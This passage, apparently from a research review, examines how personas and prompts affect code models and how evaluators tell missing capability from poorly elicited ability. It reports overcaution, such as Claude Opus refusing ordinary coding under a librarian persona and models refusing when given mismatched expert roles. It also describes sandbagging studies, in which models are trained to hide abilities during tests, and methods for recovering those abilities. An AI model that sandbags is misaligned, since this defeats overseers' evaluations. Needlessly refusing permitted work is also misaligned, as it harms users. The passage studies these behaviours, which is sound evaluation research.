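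Programmers also combine names with instructions, so it is hard to know which helped. Future Coder (2025) praised a file that makes Claude Code behave like Linus Torvalds. According to the post, the agent became blunt and verbally aggressive, stopped over-engineering and focused more on how data moves through a program. But the file also includes a "core philosophy" and principles of communication, so it is closer to Beck's combined prompt than to a name alone.

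Very few controlled tests of named experts exist. In the Copilot study, Andrey Petrov's name made no clear difference. The others are Beck's rope and Anaconda's trial, which had one program per name. None of the three combined many tasks, several programs for each prompt, tests of whether the code works, and judges who did not know which prompt had produced it. A proper test would also need a prompt that describes the expert's habits without the name, to show whether the name adds anything.

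### Personas without a famous name

Researchers have tested general expert personas much more thoroughly than named ones. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) took 221 Python tasks from real projects and tried every combination of five additions to the prompt: a persona, two examples of input and output, a request to think step by step, a list of available packages, and the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs). The 32 combinations produced 7,072 prompts, which the researchers ran three times on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral Small.

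The persona was "a software developer who follows best coding practices for maintainability", and the prompt listed some of these practices, such as writing simple, clean code and avoiding code smells. A code smell is a sign of poor style or structure that doesn't necessarily stop a program from working, such as an unused variable or a function with no description. Because the persona included instructions about quality, the study cannot separate their effect from that of the identity.

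The persona led to fewer code smells and slightly fewer correct programs, but the effect on correctness was not statistically significant for any of the three models. Information about the task made a much bigger difference, though still not a dramatic one. With GPT-4o, the best of 32 prompt combinations (the function signature and examples) produced working code 57.5% of the time, and the worst (only a request to think step by step) did so 47.1% of the time.

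The gain in quality was also limited. The smells were counted with Pylint, which checks mostly for style, and many of them were code without descriptions. The researchers counted smells only in programs that passed their tests, so prompts that solved more of the difficult tasks may have looked worse. They also measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a program. By this measure, all three models wrote simpler code than the projects' developers when given the plain request, and the persona did not make it any simpler.

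In *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM*, Dong (2025) compared five kinds of prompt, including a persona and a request for quality, on 378 tasks and three open models. Simple prompts that set constraints reduced the density of code smells by 7% to 15%. Prompts that made the model criticise and rewrite its own code lowered quality, because the model wrote longer code and referred to things that did not exist.

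Direct instructions still have a considerable effect on newer models. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests coding agents as they repeatedly extend their own code. A prompt listing kinds of wordiness and over-engineering to avoid made the code 27.5% less verbose for GPT-5.4 and 35.6% less for GPT-5.5. A measure of structural decay fell by 45.1% and 57.6%, respectively. However, the share of solutions that passed the strictest tests dropped by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the code still got worse with each extension at about the same pace as without the prompt. As in Beck's result, the structure changed when the prompt specified how it should change.

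### A librarian asked to write code

A persona can also bring in unwanted traits. In July 2026, in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then their companies' flagship models, descriptions of invented people, each several paragraphs long. Maya was an engineer who liked clear structure, Ron an engineer who liked short code, and Linnea a research librarian. The researchers had each model do 12 programming tasks five times with each description and five times with none, for a total of 480 answers.

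| Persona | Opus: tests passed | Opus: length of answer | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 3,472 characters | 96.8% | 1,569 characters |
| Maya | 86.9% | +16% | 95.7% | −3% |
| Ron | 89.7% | −30% | 96.0% | −25% |
| Linnea | 67.1% | −20% | 94.5% | −9% |

Linnea's description did not mention code or tell the model to refuse anything, but 55 of the 60 answers from Opus included a disclaimer, usually that the writer was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve answers contained no code, and one of them offered to find books and a database tutorial instead. An answer without code scored zero, so these twelve alone would have lowered the average from 92% to about 74%, which accounts for most of the drop. GPT-5.5 produced no such disclaimers or refusals.

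This bears on whether a persona works as a cue about the author or as an instruction. Opus declined the programming task without being instructed to, so it must have inferred how a librarian would respond. It could still have treated "be this person" as an instruction and followed it literally. GPT-5.5 received the same description and mostly just wrote the code, so the effect of a persona depends on the model.

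The engineer personas did not help either model pass more tests. Both models passed more than 90% without a persona, which left little room for improvement, so the experiment could not show whether an expert persona helps with harder tasks. Ron was also described as usually writing shorter code than his teammates, which could explain the shorter answers without any wider change in character.

The researchers fixed most of their analysis in advance, but they decided to count disclaimers only after seeing them. When they accounted for having only 12 tasks, the difference in correctness between the models was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The disclaimers are harder to dismiss because they appeared in most of Opus's answers to each task.

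Describing the user seems to affect code style less than giving the model a role does. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B that they were helping a developer of a particular nationality, gender and level of experience. They compared more than 35,000 programs written with 18 such descriptions and with none. The models often mentioned the developer's background, but the differences in style and maintainability were negligible, and those in security followed no consistent pattern.

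Correctness fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points on Gemini and rose by 3.4% to 5.7% on GPT-OSS. All 18 descriptions helped GPT-OSS, so the described person's background can't have been the main reason for the improvement. Perhaps the extra text changed how the model approached the task, whoever it described.

### Asking for "better code" again and again

In January 2025, the data scientist Max Woolf tried the prompt "write better code", which names no expert and gives almost no guidance. He first asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a Python program that takes a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and finds the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. The first program was correct and took 657 milliseconds. Woolf then replied with the prompt four times.

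| Reply | Speed compared with the first program | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times as fast | Digit sums worked out in advance |
| 2 | 5.1 times as fast | Crashed until Woolf fixed it |
| 3 | 4.1 times as fast | Longer code, with one improvement undone |
| 4 | About 100 times as fast | Unrequested monitoring tools and a formatted report |

Claude's default program was much slower than what it could write. The words "write better code" contain no facts about programming, so Claude already knew the techniques that made the program faster, including Numba, a library that translates Python into much faster machine code. But the first program was a reasonable answer, since it was short, readable and correct, and the request had not mentioned speed.

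Woolf then started again with rules that required fully optimised code, which he defined as using efficient algorithms and running work in parallel where appropriate, with no unnecessary code. He also told Claude to plan the optimisations first. The first program from this prompt was 59 times as fast as the original, and much shorter than the program that had taken four rounds of "write better code". The rules mention some techniques, so part of this gain came from the information in them, not just the framing.

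Further rounds introduced bugs. Claude replaced the digit-sum calculation with a quicker one that works only for numbers written in hexadecimal (base 16). The digits of 16 add up to 7, but 16 is written 10 in hexadecimal, so the new code gave 1. Claude did not fix the error until Woolf pointed it out, and the corrected program was 95 times as fast as the original. The program still did not remove duplicates, a simple improvement, although a million numbers drawn from only 100,000 possible values must include at least 900,000 repeats.

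Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted the same mixture of real improvements, new bugs and code in the wordy style of large companies. He was once surprised that telling a model to do better could work. He explains that the model in effect keeps no memory between requests, so it bases each reply on the conversation so far. "Write better code" therefore amounts to a request to revise an existing program, which can be easier than writing the best version first.

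Woolf also told Claude it would be fined $100 for code that was not fully optimised. The threat probably had little effect. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) tested persuasive wording on real software maintenance tasks and found minimal effects on most measures of quality, while the choice of model mattered much more.

Woolf's trial covers one problem and one conversation for each approach, and a later controlled comparison was less encouraging. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) tested several models over up to 12 rounds of revision. On the coding tasks, the strongest models passed the most tests on the first attempt (up to 90% for Claude with one prompt), and their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. With vague requests for improvement, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Another model, acting as judge, rated the code from specific requests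 as better, but the gains could be small. With the prompt that produced the most logically sound code, Claude's soundness score rose from 5.00 to 5.19 by the twelfth round.

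## Do expert personas make a model more accurate?

On questions with known answers, telling a model it is an expert usually leaves its accuracy about the same. Expert personas do change how the answers read, and other models that grade the answers often prefer them written that way. Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and general advice, not from code, but it covers many more personas and models than the coding experiments do.

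### An early claim

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write its own expert personas. They showed it three instructions, each with a description of a suitable expert, and it wrote a similar description for every new instruction. Asked to describe the structure of an atom, it described a physicist who specialises in atoms, then answered as that physicist. When GPT-4 compared 500 such answers with GPT-3.5's ordinary ones, it preferred the expert version 48.5% of the time and the ordinary version 23% of the time.

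Nobody checked whether the expert answers were more often correct. They were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108, and models that grade text tend to favour long answers. The researchers thought the extra length might be a sign of thoroughness.

The description also accounted for some of the difference between the answers. It listed what the physicist knew, including the particles in an atom, electron shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer mentioned the electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces, and the ordinary answer mentioned neither. GPT-3.5 wrote the description, so it already had these facts, but the persona served as an outline for the answer. A fixed sentence telling the model to imagine it was an expert in the field left the average answer length at 109 words.

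### Tests with known answers

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023, later extended to models from 2024), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles, made up of 112 occupations and 50 relationships such as friend or mother. They added each role to 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and ran the prompts on nine open models. No role did significantly better than the question alone, and a few did worse. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a legal question, beat mismatched ones by only about 0.4 percentage points.

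The researchers also picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, and accuracy then rose significantly. Luck could produce such a gain even if no role suited a question better than the others. Suppose that a model usually gets a question wrong, and that each of the 162 roles has an independent 2% chance of tipping it to the right answer. At least one role would then succeed 96% of the time. This advantage, which Codex also got from 100 attempts per problem, depends on having an answer key. When Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to choose a role in advance, most did barely better than a random choice, as we would expect if the gain came from luck.

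A 2025 experiment at the Wharton business school reached a similar result with harder questions. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Basil, Meincke and colleagues gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Weaker roles did have an effect. Asking the models to answer as a toddler, for example, lowered accuracy in four of the six. Some models also refused to answer when given the wrong kind of expert role, in some cases on more than 10 of 25 attempts. The librarian persona had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.8 when it had to write code.

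Personas therefore seem to lower accuracy more easily than they raise it. Similarly, when Karvonen's chess model played from the normal starting position, lowering its estimate of the players' skill had a far larger effect than raising it. Telling an assistant to be competent adds little if it already tries to answer correctly, but telling it to be ignorant can make its answers worse.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open models on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some personas were fixed for the whole task, such as "an expert in math". For others, a model read each question and wrote three expert personas of increasing specialisation, for example in law, constitutional law, and constitutional challenges to state statutes.

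Personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, and its moderately specialised experts improved 37% of tasks and harmed none. With Gemma-2-27B, the most specialised experts harmed 22% of tasks, twice as many as they helped. Across all models, the fixed experts had no significant effect, while the specialised ones written for each question produced significant gains. Each step up in specialisation added about 0.8 percentage points.

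Part of that small gain may come from information in the persona. In one task, the model has to answer from a passage that contradicts well-known facts. The researchers' sample persona for this task was an expert at applying information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". This tells the model how to do the task, just as a security prompt can tell it the fix. The added information may also help explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues found gains from tailored experts when Zheng found none from plain job titles.

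### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models personas that should not matter, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". They tested twelve names and six colours, and for each task they recorded the largest drop from the score without a persona. This drop was significant on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and some scores fell by almost 30 percentage points.

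Choosing the worst of several results exaggerates the effect. If names made no difference, each one would still look significantly harmful by chance on about 2.5% of tasks, and the worst of twelve independent names would look harmful on about 26%. For six colours the figure is about 14%, which matches the result for the smallest Qwen model. But chance cannot explain the 59% that Llama-3.1-70B showed with colours. The researchers also estimated average effects, which do not depend on the worst case, and found that names and colours still lowered scores significantly.

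On 3% to 14% of tasks, every irrelevant persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, did better than the plain prompt. These details contain no useful mathematics, so something else about the extra sentence must have helped. GPT-OSS-120B similarly wrote more correct code with all 18 descriptions of the developer it was helping. Comparing an expert persona only with no persona therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of adding any persona. Irrelevant personas of the same length make a better control.

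The researchers tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers, and having them answer without a persona first and then revise. These measures made the two largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, less sensitive to names and colours, but lowered the scores of the smaller ones.

### Style and knowledge

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) proposes an explanation for the mixed results. A model learns facts mainly in pre-training, and tone, format and when to refuse mainly in post-training. A persona is an instruction, so it should act on what the model learned in post-training. It can make an answer more formal or cautious, but it cannot add a fact. The researchers suggest that it may even interfere with recall, by putting the model into an instruction-following mode when it only needs to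 recall a fact.

The tests covered six open models and twelve personas, each written at several lengths. The main figures apparently come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small assistant model. The persona was an expert for MMLU and a "safety monitor" for JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to trick a model into harmful answers.

| Length of persona | MMLU: correct answers | JailbreakBench: refusals |
|---|---|---|
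| No persona | 71.6% | 53.2% |
| One short sentence | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| A full paragraph | 66.3% | 70.9% |

Longer personas moved both results further, as the explanation predicts. The safety gain was 14 more refusals among 79 prompts. All 79 were harmful, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly, and the test cannot show whether the safety monitor would also refuse harmless ones.

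The theory also predicts that personas will have stronger effects, in both directions, on models with more training in following system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. This held for the three ordinary assistants. Personas lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.4 points in Mistral, 2.7 in Qwen and 22.1 in Llama, and raised the average refusal rate by 1.9, 7.0 and 9.1 points, respectively.

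Llama's large drop probably has little to do with knowledge, though. Its accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The persona for those questions was just a helpful assistant, and Llama scored 68.0% with the same persona on a different group of subjects. Hu and colleagues scored these questions by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, rather than letting it write out an answer. A persona can change what the model is likely to write next, for instance a sentence instead of a bare letter, and this can spoil the comparison even if the model could still answer correctly.

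Another result that seems to support the theory is also doubtful. Two of the models had extra training to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and they refused almost no harmful requests, with or without a safety persona. The researchers conclude that this training removed the models' tendency to refuse, so the persona had nothing to amplify. But they limited answers in the safety tests to 256 tokens, or fewer than 200 words. Such models usually reason at length first, so the limit may have cut them off before they refused.

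The judged questions fit the theory less well. A separate model scored answers from 1 to 10 in eight categories, with ten questions in each. Expert personas raised the scores for extracting information (by 0.65), science (0.60) and reasoning (0.40), and lowered those for coding (0.65), humanities (0.20) and maths (0.10). Hu and colleagues count reasoning and science as matters of style and format, and maths and coding as matters of knowledge, but one could easily argue for a different division. The drop in coding, from 7.40 to 6.75, is well within the margins of error, and the paper's full results give different figures for some of the other categories.

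Mistral's results contradict the theory. Its average score fell from 8.74 to 7.16 with expert personas, and it did worse in all eight categories, including writing and roleplay, where a persona should help most. In the 27-task experiment, expert personas tended to hurt performance in physics and engineering, but they helped or did no harm in history for every model, even though history depends heavily on remembered facts.

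A weaker version of the explanation fits the data better. Personas readily change how a model presents an answer and whether it answers at all, but they rarely add to what it knows. For code, the line between style and knowledge is even less clear, because models also gain coding skill in post-training, where developers reward them for programs that pass tests.

### How the measure decides the result

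An exam with an answer key measures only whether answers are right. A model that grades answers also responds to their length, structure and tone, which are what a persona changes most. A persona can therefore raise the grades a model gives without raising exam scores.

Hu and colleagues ran into this problem when they had Mistral grade its own maths answers one at a time. It scored the answer written under the maths persona higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. When a larger model graded Mistral's answers to a standard set of maths questions, the persona lowered the average from 9.05 to 6.10. One question asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without the persona, Mistral correctly answered 35/36, because only a pair of ones totals less than 3. With the persona, it started by wrongly adding 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes.

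The researchers concluded that Mistral was rewarding longer and more elaborate answers. They switched to showing it both answers together, twice, in opposite orders, and counted a win for the persona only if Mistral chose its answer both times. This prevents position bias from producing a win, but a judge could still prefer the longer answer both times. Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in their 2023 comparison, but a bias toward length could still have affected it.

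The same judge model can reach opposite verdicts on expert personas depending on what it scores. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no persona and with several kinds of expert persona. For the best-matched kind, a search found likely experts among 38 roles and another model picked one. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers out of 5 without being shown which prompt had produced each one.

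| What Claude scored | No persona | Best-matched expert |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.550 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.809 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.005 |
| Average of all six measures | 4.390 | 4.382 |

The persona improved depth but reduced clarity, so whether to recommend it depends on which one is measured. Averaging the scores hides both effects. Accuracy hardly changed, although the accuracy scores are Claude's judgment, since open-ended questions have no answer key.

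The effect of a persona also depended on the kind of question. On the 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the matched expert scored slightly higher than no persona, at 4.403 against 4.376. On the 284 requests for an explanation, such as how two software architectures differ, it scored lower, at 4.319 against 4.435. Across all the technology questions, answers without a persona scored highest. A programmer who asks for an explanation may therefore get a clearer one by leaving out the expert persona.

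### Do newer models respond less to framing?

Newer models might need less help from a prompt because post-training has taught them to reason carefully and follow instructions. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people first expected personas to help a lot, "but it matters less today". The article doesn't compare generations of models to support this.

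The closest study did not test personas. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) repeated part of the coding experiment by Khojah and colleagues on 218 Python tasks, with an older and a newer model from each of three families. They tested techniques such as including solved examples and asking the model to think step by step. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the gains from structured prompts shrank or turned into losses. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, two of the techniques still helped substantially, and the Mistral models gave mixed results. These models, all from 2024 or earlier, show no single trend. Rudyk and colleagues also summarise earlier work on o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Such models often did as well or better with a simple request, while GPT-4o still gained from structured prompts.

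Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a prompt on grade-school maths problems that called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with this prompt and 93 with a plain request to think step by step. GPT-5 did worse with the special prompt, solving 94.0% of 1,317 problems against 96.4%. Khan thinks the rules kept the weaker model from making careless assumptions but led the stronger one to read problems too literally. Because the prompt combined a persona with rules, the rules may account for the whole effect. It is also unclear which model Khan tested as GPT-5, since the version label is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

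Hu and colleagues found that almost any persona raised the judged scores for reasoning, coding and science in the two models that imitate DeepSeek-R1. The Llama-based model's coding score rose from 5.70 without a persona to an average of 6.13 across all twelve personas, and to 6.30 with the matching one, so most of the gain didn't depend on expertise. The researchers suspect that any long introduction triggers the habit of reasoning at length. Both models are small, and expert personas still lowered their MMLU accuracy, by 2.6 points in one and 18.2 in the other.

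A model's size is a poor proxy for its generation, and the findings on size conflict. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models in the same series were less sensitive to prompt wording. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models were no better at ignoring names and colours, though they did gain more from experts tailored to the question. Zheng and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its response to personas. The first result concerns wording in general, so a model could become less sensitive to rephrased questions and still react to a role.

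The librarian experiment used the newest models of any of these persona tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but its coding tasks were too easy to show whether an expert persona helps them. Measuring the trend directly would require testing successive versions of one model with the same expert personas, an irrelevant persona as a control, and questions hard enough that the newest version still gets many wrong.

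## How can an evaluator tell a missing capability from one the prompt failed to draw out?

General security reminders, famous names and expert personas mostly made little difference to whether code worked or was safe. The models may have lacked the skill, or they may have had it and the prompts failed to draw it out. To find out which, an evaluator has to try stronger methods than prompting on the same tasks and compare the scores.

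### The share of the gap that a prompt closes

The comparison needs three scores. D is the default score, P is the best score that any prompt reached, and C is the score under the strongest elicitation the evaluator tried, whether or not that was a prompt. Then:

```
share of the gap closed by prompting = (P − D) / (C − D)
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's joint pass rate is 40% by default, 50% with the best prompt and 65% after fine-tuning on a few correct programs. Prompting closes 10 points of the 25-point gap between the default and fine-tuned rates, or 40% of it. The same calculation works for vulnerability rates, where lower is better, because the change from prompting and the change from fine-tuning are then both negative.

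If each stronger method still solves everything that the weaker one solved, which an evaluator can check task by task, the three scores also divide the tasks into four groups:

| Share of tasks | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| 40% | Only the plain request |
| 10% | A better prompt |
| 15% | Something stronger than a prompt |
| 35% | Unknown, because every method failed |

Only the tasks in the last row may be beyond the model.

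Fine-tuning is not always the strongest method, so C has to be the best score from any method. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) used a similar formula to measure how far several methods moved a model toward very short answers. The model's ordinary answers averaged 303 words. A prompt cut the average to 55 words, closing 94.8% of the gap. Fine-tuning raised it to 346 words, which gives a share of −16.5%. The fine-tuned model's median answer was 76 words, but it sometimes repeated itself at great length. Measured by medians, fine-tuning closed 86.9% of the gap. This experiment measured style, which prompts change easily, so the ranking could be different for code.

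### Why C is only a lower bound

An evaluator's estimate of a model's capability covers only the methods that evaluator tried. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. When testing translation from French, a prompt that asks for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

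By Gwern's rule about sampling, failed prompts can't prove a model lacks a capability in this sense. This definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out, which C includes. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who introduced themselves that way would have underestimated those models.

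Apart from measurement error, C can only err by being too low, which would overstate the share of the gap that prompting closes. If another team raised C in the invented example from 65% to 80%, the same prompt would close 25% of the gap instead of 40%. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that better post-training or surrounding software may appear after a model's release, so C can also rise over time.

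METR (2024) measured how much elicitation improved GPT-4's performance on 195 agent tasks, such as building a small web server or repairing a faulty one. The version without post-training succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had the model propose eight actions at every step so that a second model could choose the best. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

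METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. It had spent only a day or two prompting the untrained version, so the 5% figure is probably too low. Two publicly available agent programs also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a low score can come from the software around the model.

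### Six tests, from spotting a flaw to fine-tuning

When a model writes a database function that pastes a visitor's input into the query, an evaluator can give the model more and more help and see what changes.

| Test | What the evaluator does | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the flaw | Shows the model safe and unsafe functions and asks which have a weakness | It can recognise the weakness |
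| Fix it when told | Says that the function allows SQL injection and asks for a repair | It knows a remedy |
| Write it with the flaw named | Adds "avoid SQL injection" to the original request | It can apply the remedy while writing |
| Write it after an example | Shows a safe program that deals with a different weakness | It knew the remedy and needed a sign that security mattered |
| Write it many times | Collects 100 answers to the plain request | It can write safe code but does so unreliably |
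| Write it after light fine-tuning | Trains the model on a few correct programs and tests it on new tasks | The skill was within easy reach |

The test for spotting flaws has to include safe functions, because a model that flagged every function would catch every flaw. A model that flags 80% of the unsafe functions and 75% of the safe ones can barely tell them apart. A model could also fail this test and still write safe queries out of habit, so the evaluator should run the other tests too.

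The evaluator should check repaired code with both unit tests and an attack. If a model can identify a flaw but not repair it, it probably lacks knowledge of the remedy, so a prompt containing the remedy should help but a general reminder should not.

If the model can repair the function but still writes the unsafe version even when the request names the flaw, it has the knowledge but fails to apply it while handling the rest of the task. Rewording the request is then unlikely to help much, whereas a separate review step uses the repair ability the model has already shown.

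The example program must not contain the answer, as the safe database function shown to Copilot did. An evaluator could instead show a program that handles uploaded files safely, which contains nothing about database queries. If the model then passes the name to its query as a parameter, the example can only have hinted that security mattered.

Repeated sampling finds rare successes, as it did with Codex. If all 100 attempts fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3%. A program that passes unit tests and survives attacks is seldom an accident, whereas some correct answers on a multiple-choice exam would be lucky guesses.

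METR's guidelines help to interpret the failures that remain. A failure caused by missing knowledge counts as spurious if one piece of text, the same for every task, would fix it, and as real if each task needs its own hint. For example, a model that needs a standing instruction to use query parameters has a spurious failure, while one that needs to be told about a different flaw in every library has a real one. METR also expects that an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct a spurious failure of behaviour, such as an agent giving up early.

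METR has a third category, "tradeoffs", for failures with an easy fix that hurts performance on other tasks. A security prompt that removes injection flaws but breaks working programs belongs there. An evaluator who tested it only on tasks prone to security flaws would mistake it for an improvement with no downside.

### Models with a hidden ability

Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model has a capability, so an evaluator can't use one to check whether these tests are correct. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a hidden ability. They trained each model to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the password gave no help with the task, the model's score with the password showed how much ability it had. The researchers then tried to recover that ability without the password.

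The code experiment used 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 could solve. The model with the hidden ability had 7 billion parameters and imitated a model with about 1 billion. The researchers report the exact code scores only in graphs, which show a clear pattern.

| Method | What it requires | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers | A few correct programs | Most of the hidden coding ability |
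| Fine-tuning on a mediocre model's answers | Programs that are often wrong | More than the mediocre model's own score, but less than the full ability |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to check programs, but no correct examples | Most of the coding ability, if the visible answers were good enough to start from |
| Prompting (maths and exam questions only) | Solved examples, guesses at the password or simple tricks | Nothing, unless the prompt nearly matched the password |

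On tasks with long answers, such as code, training on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took several hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a whole program.

An evaluator who fine-tunes a strong model on a weaker model's answers may get a score well below what the strong model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this point about Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 in dangerous fields, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

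Reinforcement learning works only if some of the model's answers are already correct. In one version, the model wrote 640 programs in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on 64 of the best each time. The method did worse on maths, where the imitated model was so poor that there were few correct answers to reward, and it failed when the model's visible behaviour was random text. A failed attempt at reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing.

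The study's evidence against prompting is weaker than it seems. The researchers did not test prompts on code, and they did not consider the models a good test of prompting because they had made no special effort to make them resist it. But their maths experiment does show that ten solved examples in a prompt can have no effect on a model that already has the ability and would show it after a little training.

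Hofstätter and colleagues built more models of this kind for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reuses two of them and describes fine-tuning on correct examples as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models built on Llama-3.3-70B and trained some of them to sandbag, or conceal an ability during a test, by underperforming on certain exams. Another team had to identify those models. After 160 hours of work on prompts, transcripts and the models' internal activity, the testers classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

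Fine-tuning was much better at restoring the scores. Training on one correct example from the relevant exam brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. The testers also had another 80 hours in which they could train the models, but this time they classified only two of the five correctly because training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. A rise after fine-tuning shows that the default score was too low, but it doesn't show why.

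These successes may make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an elicitation method may work on a model only because the ability was poorly hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to perform well with the password, which may make the ability easier to recover than one a model learned incidentally from its training data. When they trained small models to hide an ability from the beginning, instead of adding the password later, recovery took two to four times as many examples, though still few overall.

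### Did fine-tuning reveal the skill or teach it?

If a model writes safe queries only after training on safe queries, the training may have taught it to write them. The password experiments avoid this objection because the models were built to have the ability, but the objection is serious for ordinary models. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepts that a few examples can change a model substantially but warns that such changes don't always carry over to harder abilities.

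The number of examples a model needs to improve is one clue. A single correct program can't contain the techniques needed for hundreds of unrelated problems, so a large jump after one example suggests the ability was already there. A skill the model has to learn should improve more gradually with more examples. In the password experiments, fine-tuning on 512 examples was not much better than fine-tuning on 4, except on the multiple-choice questions. This clue can mislead, since recovery on those questions was slow even though the model already had the knowledge.

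An evaluator can also train a model on one kind of problem and test it on another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on examples from one branch of maths recovered hidden ability in the others, and that a model with hidden abilities in both maths and code improved at both after training on only one. For security, the evaluator could fine-tune on programs that handle uploaded files safely and then ask for database queries. If the model starts writing parameterized queries, it can't have learned to do so from the file programs.

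If a model doesn't improve after training on examples, it may lack the capability, or the examples may have failed to draw it out. Examples from a subject in which the model had not been hiding its ability did little to restore its performance in subjects where it had, and Taylor and colleagues found the same with exams. The training examples may need to resemble the test, but that is also when it is most plausible that they taught the model the skill.

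An evaluator can train the model on bad examples as a further check. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on the weak model's own answers, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though much less than with good examples. Fine-tuning can therefore help a little regardless of what the examples contain. The evaluator could also give the same training to an older or smaller model that probably lacks the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill.

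Nobody has run this full set of controls on security prompts. Until someone does, C from fine-tuning on safe code measures what a model can do after a little training, which may include abilities the training added.

### The best of twenty prompts

Chance can produce a gap even when no prompt helps. Suppose that an evaluator writes 20 prompts that are equally good and scores each one on its own 100 tasks. With every prompt, the model's true success rate is 50%. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true rate, is 5 points:

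```
sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05
```

The best of 20 independent scores averages about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so it comes out at about 59% here. If the evaluator reports that score as P, with D at 50% and C at 70%, prompting seems to close 45% of the gap between D and C even though it has closed none. The next table shows the average best score for other numbers of prompts and tasks.

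| Tasks per prompt | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 59% | 63% |
| 400 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| 1,600 | 51% | 52% | 53% |

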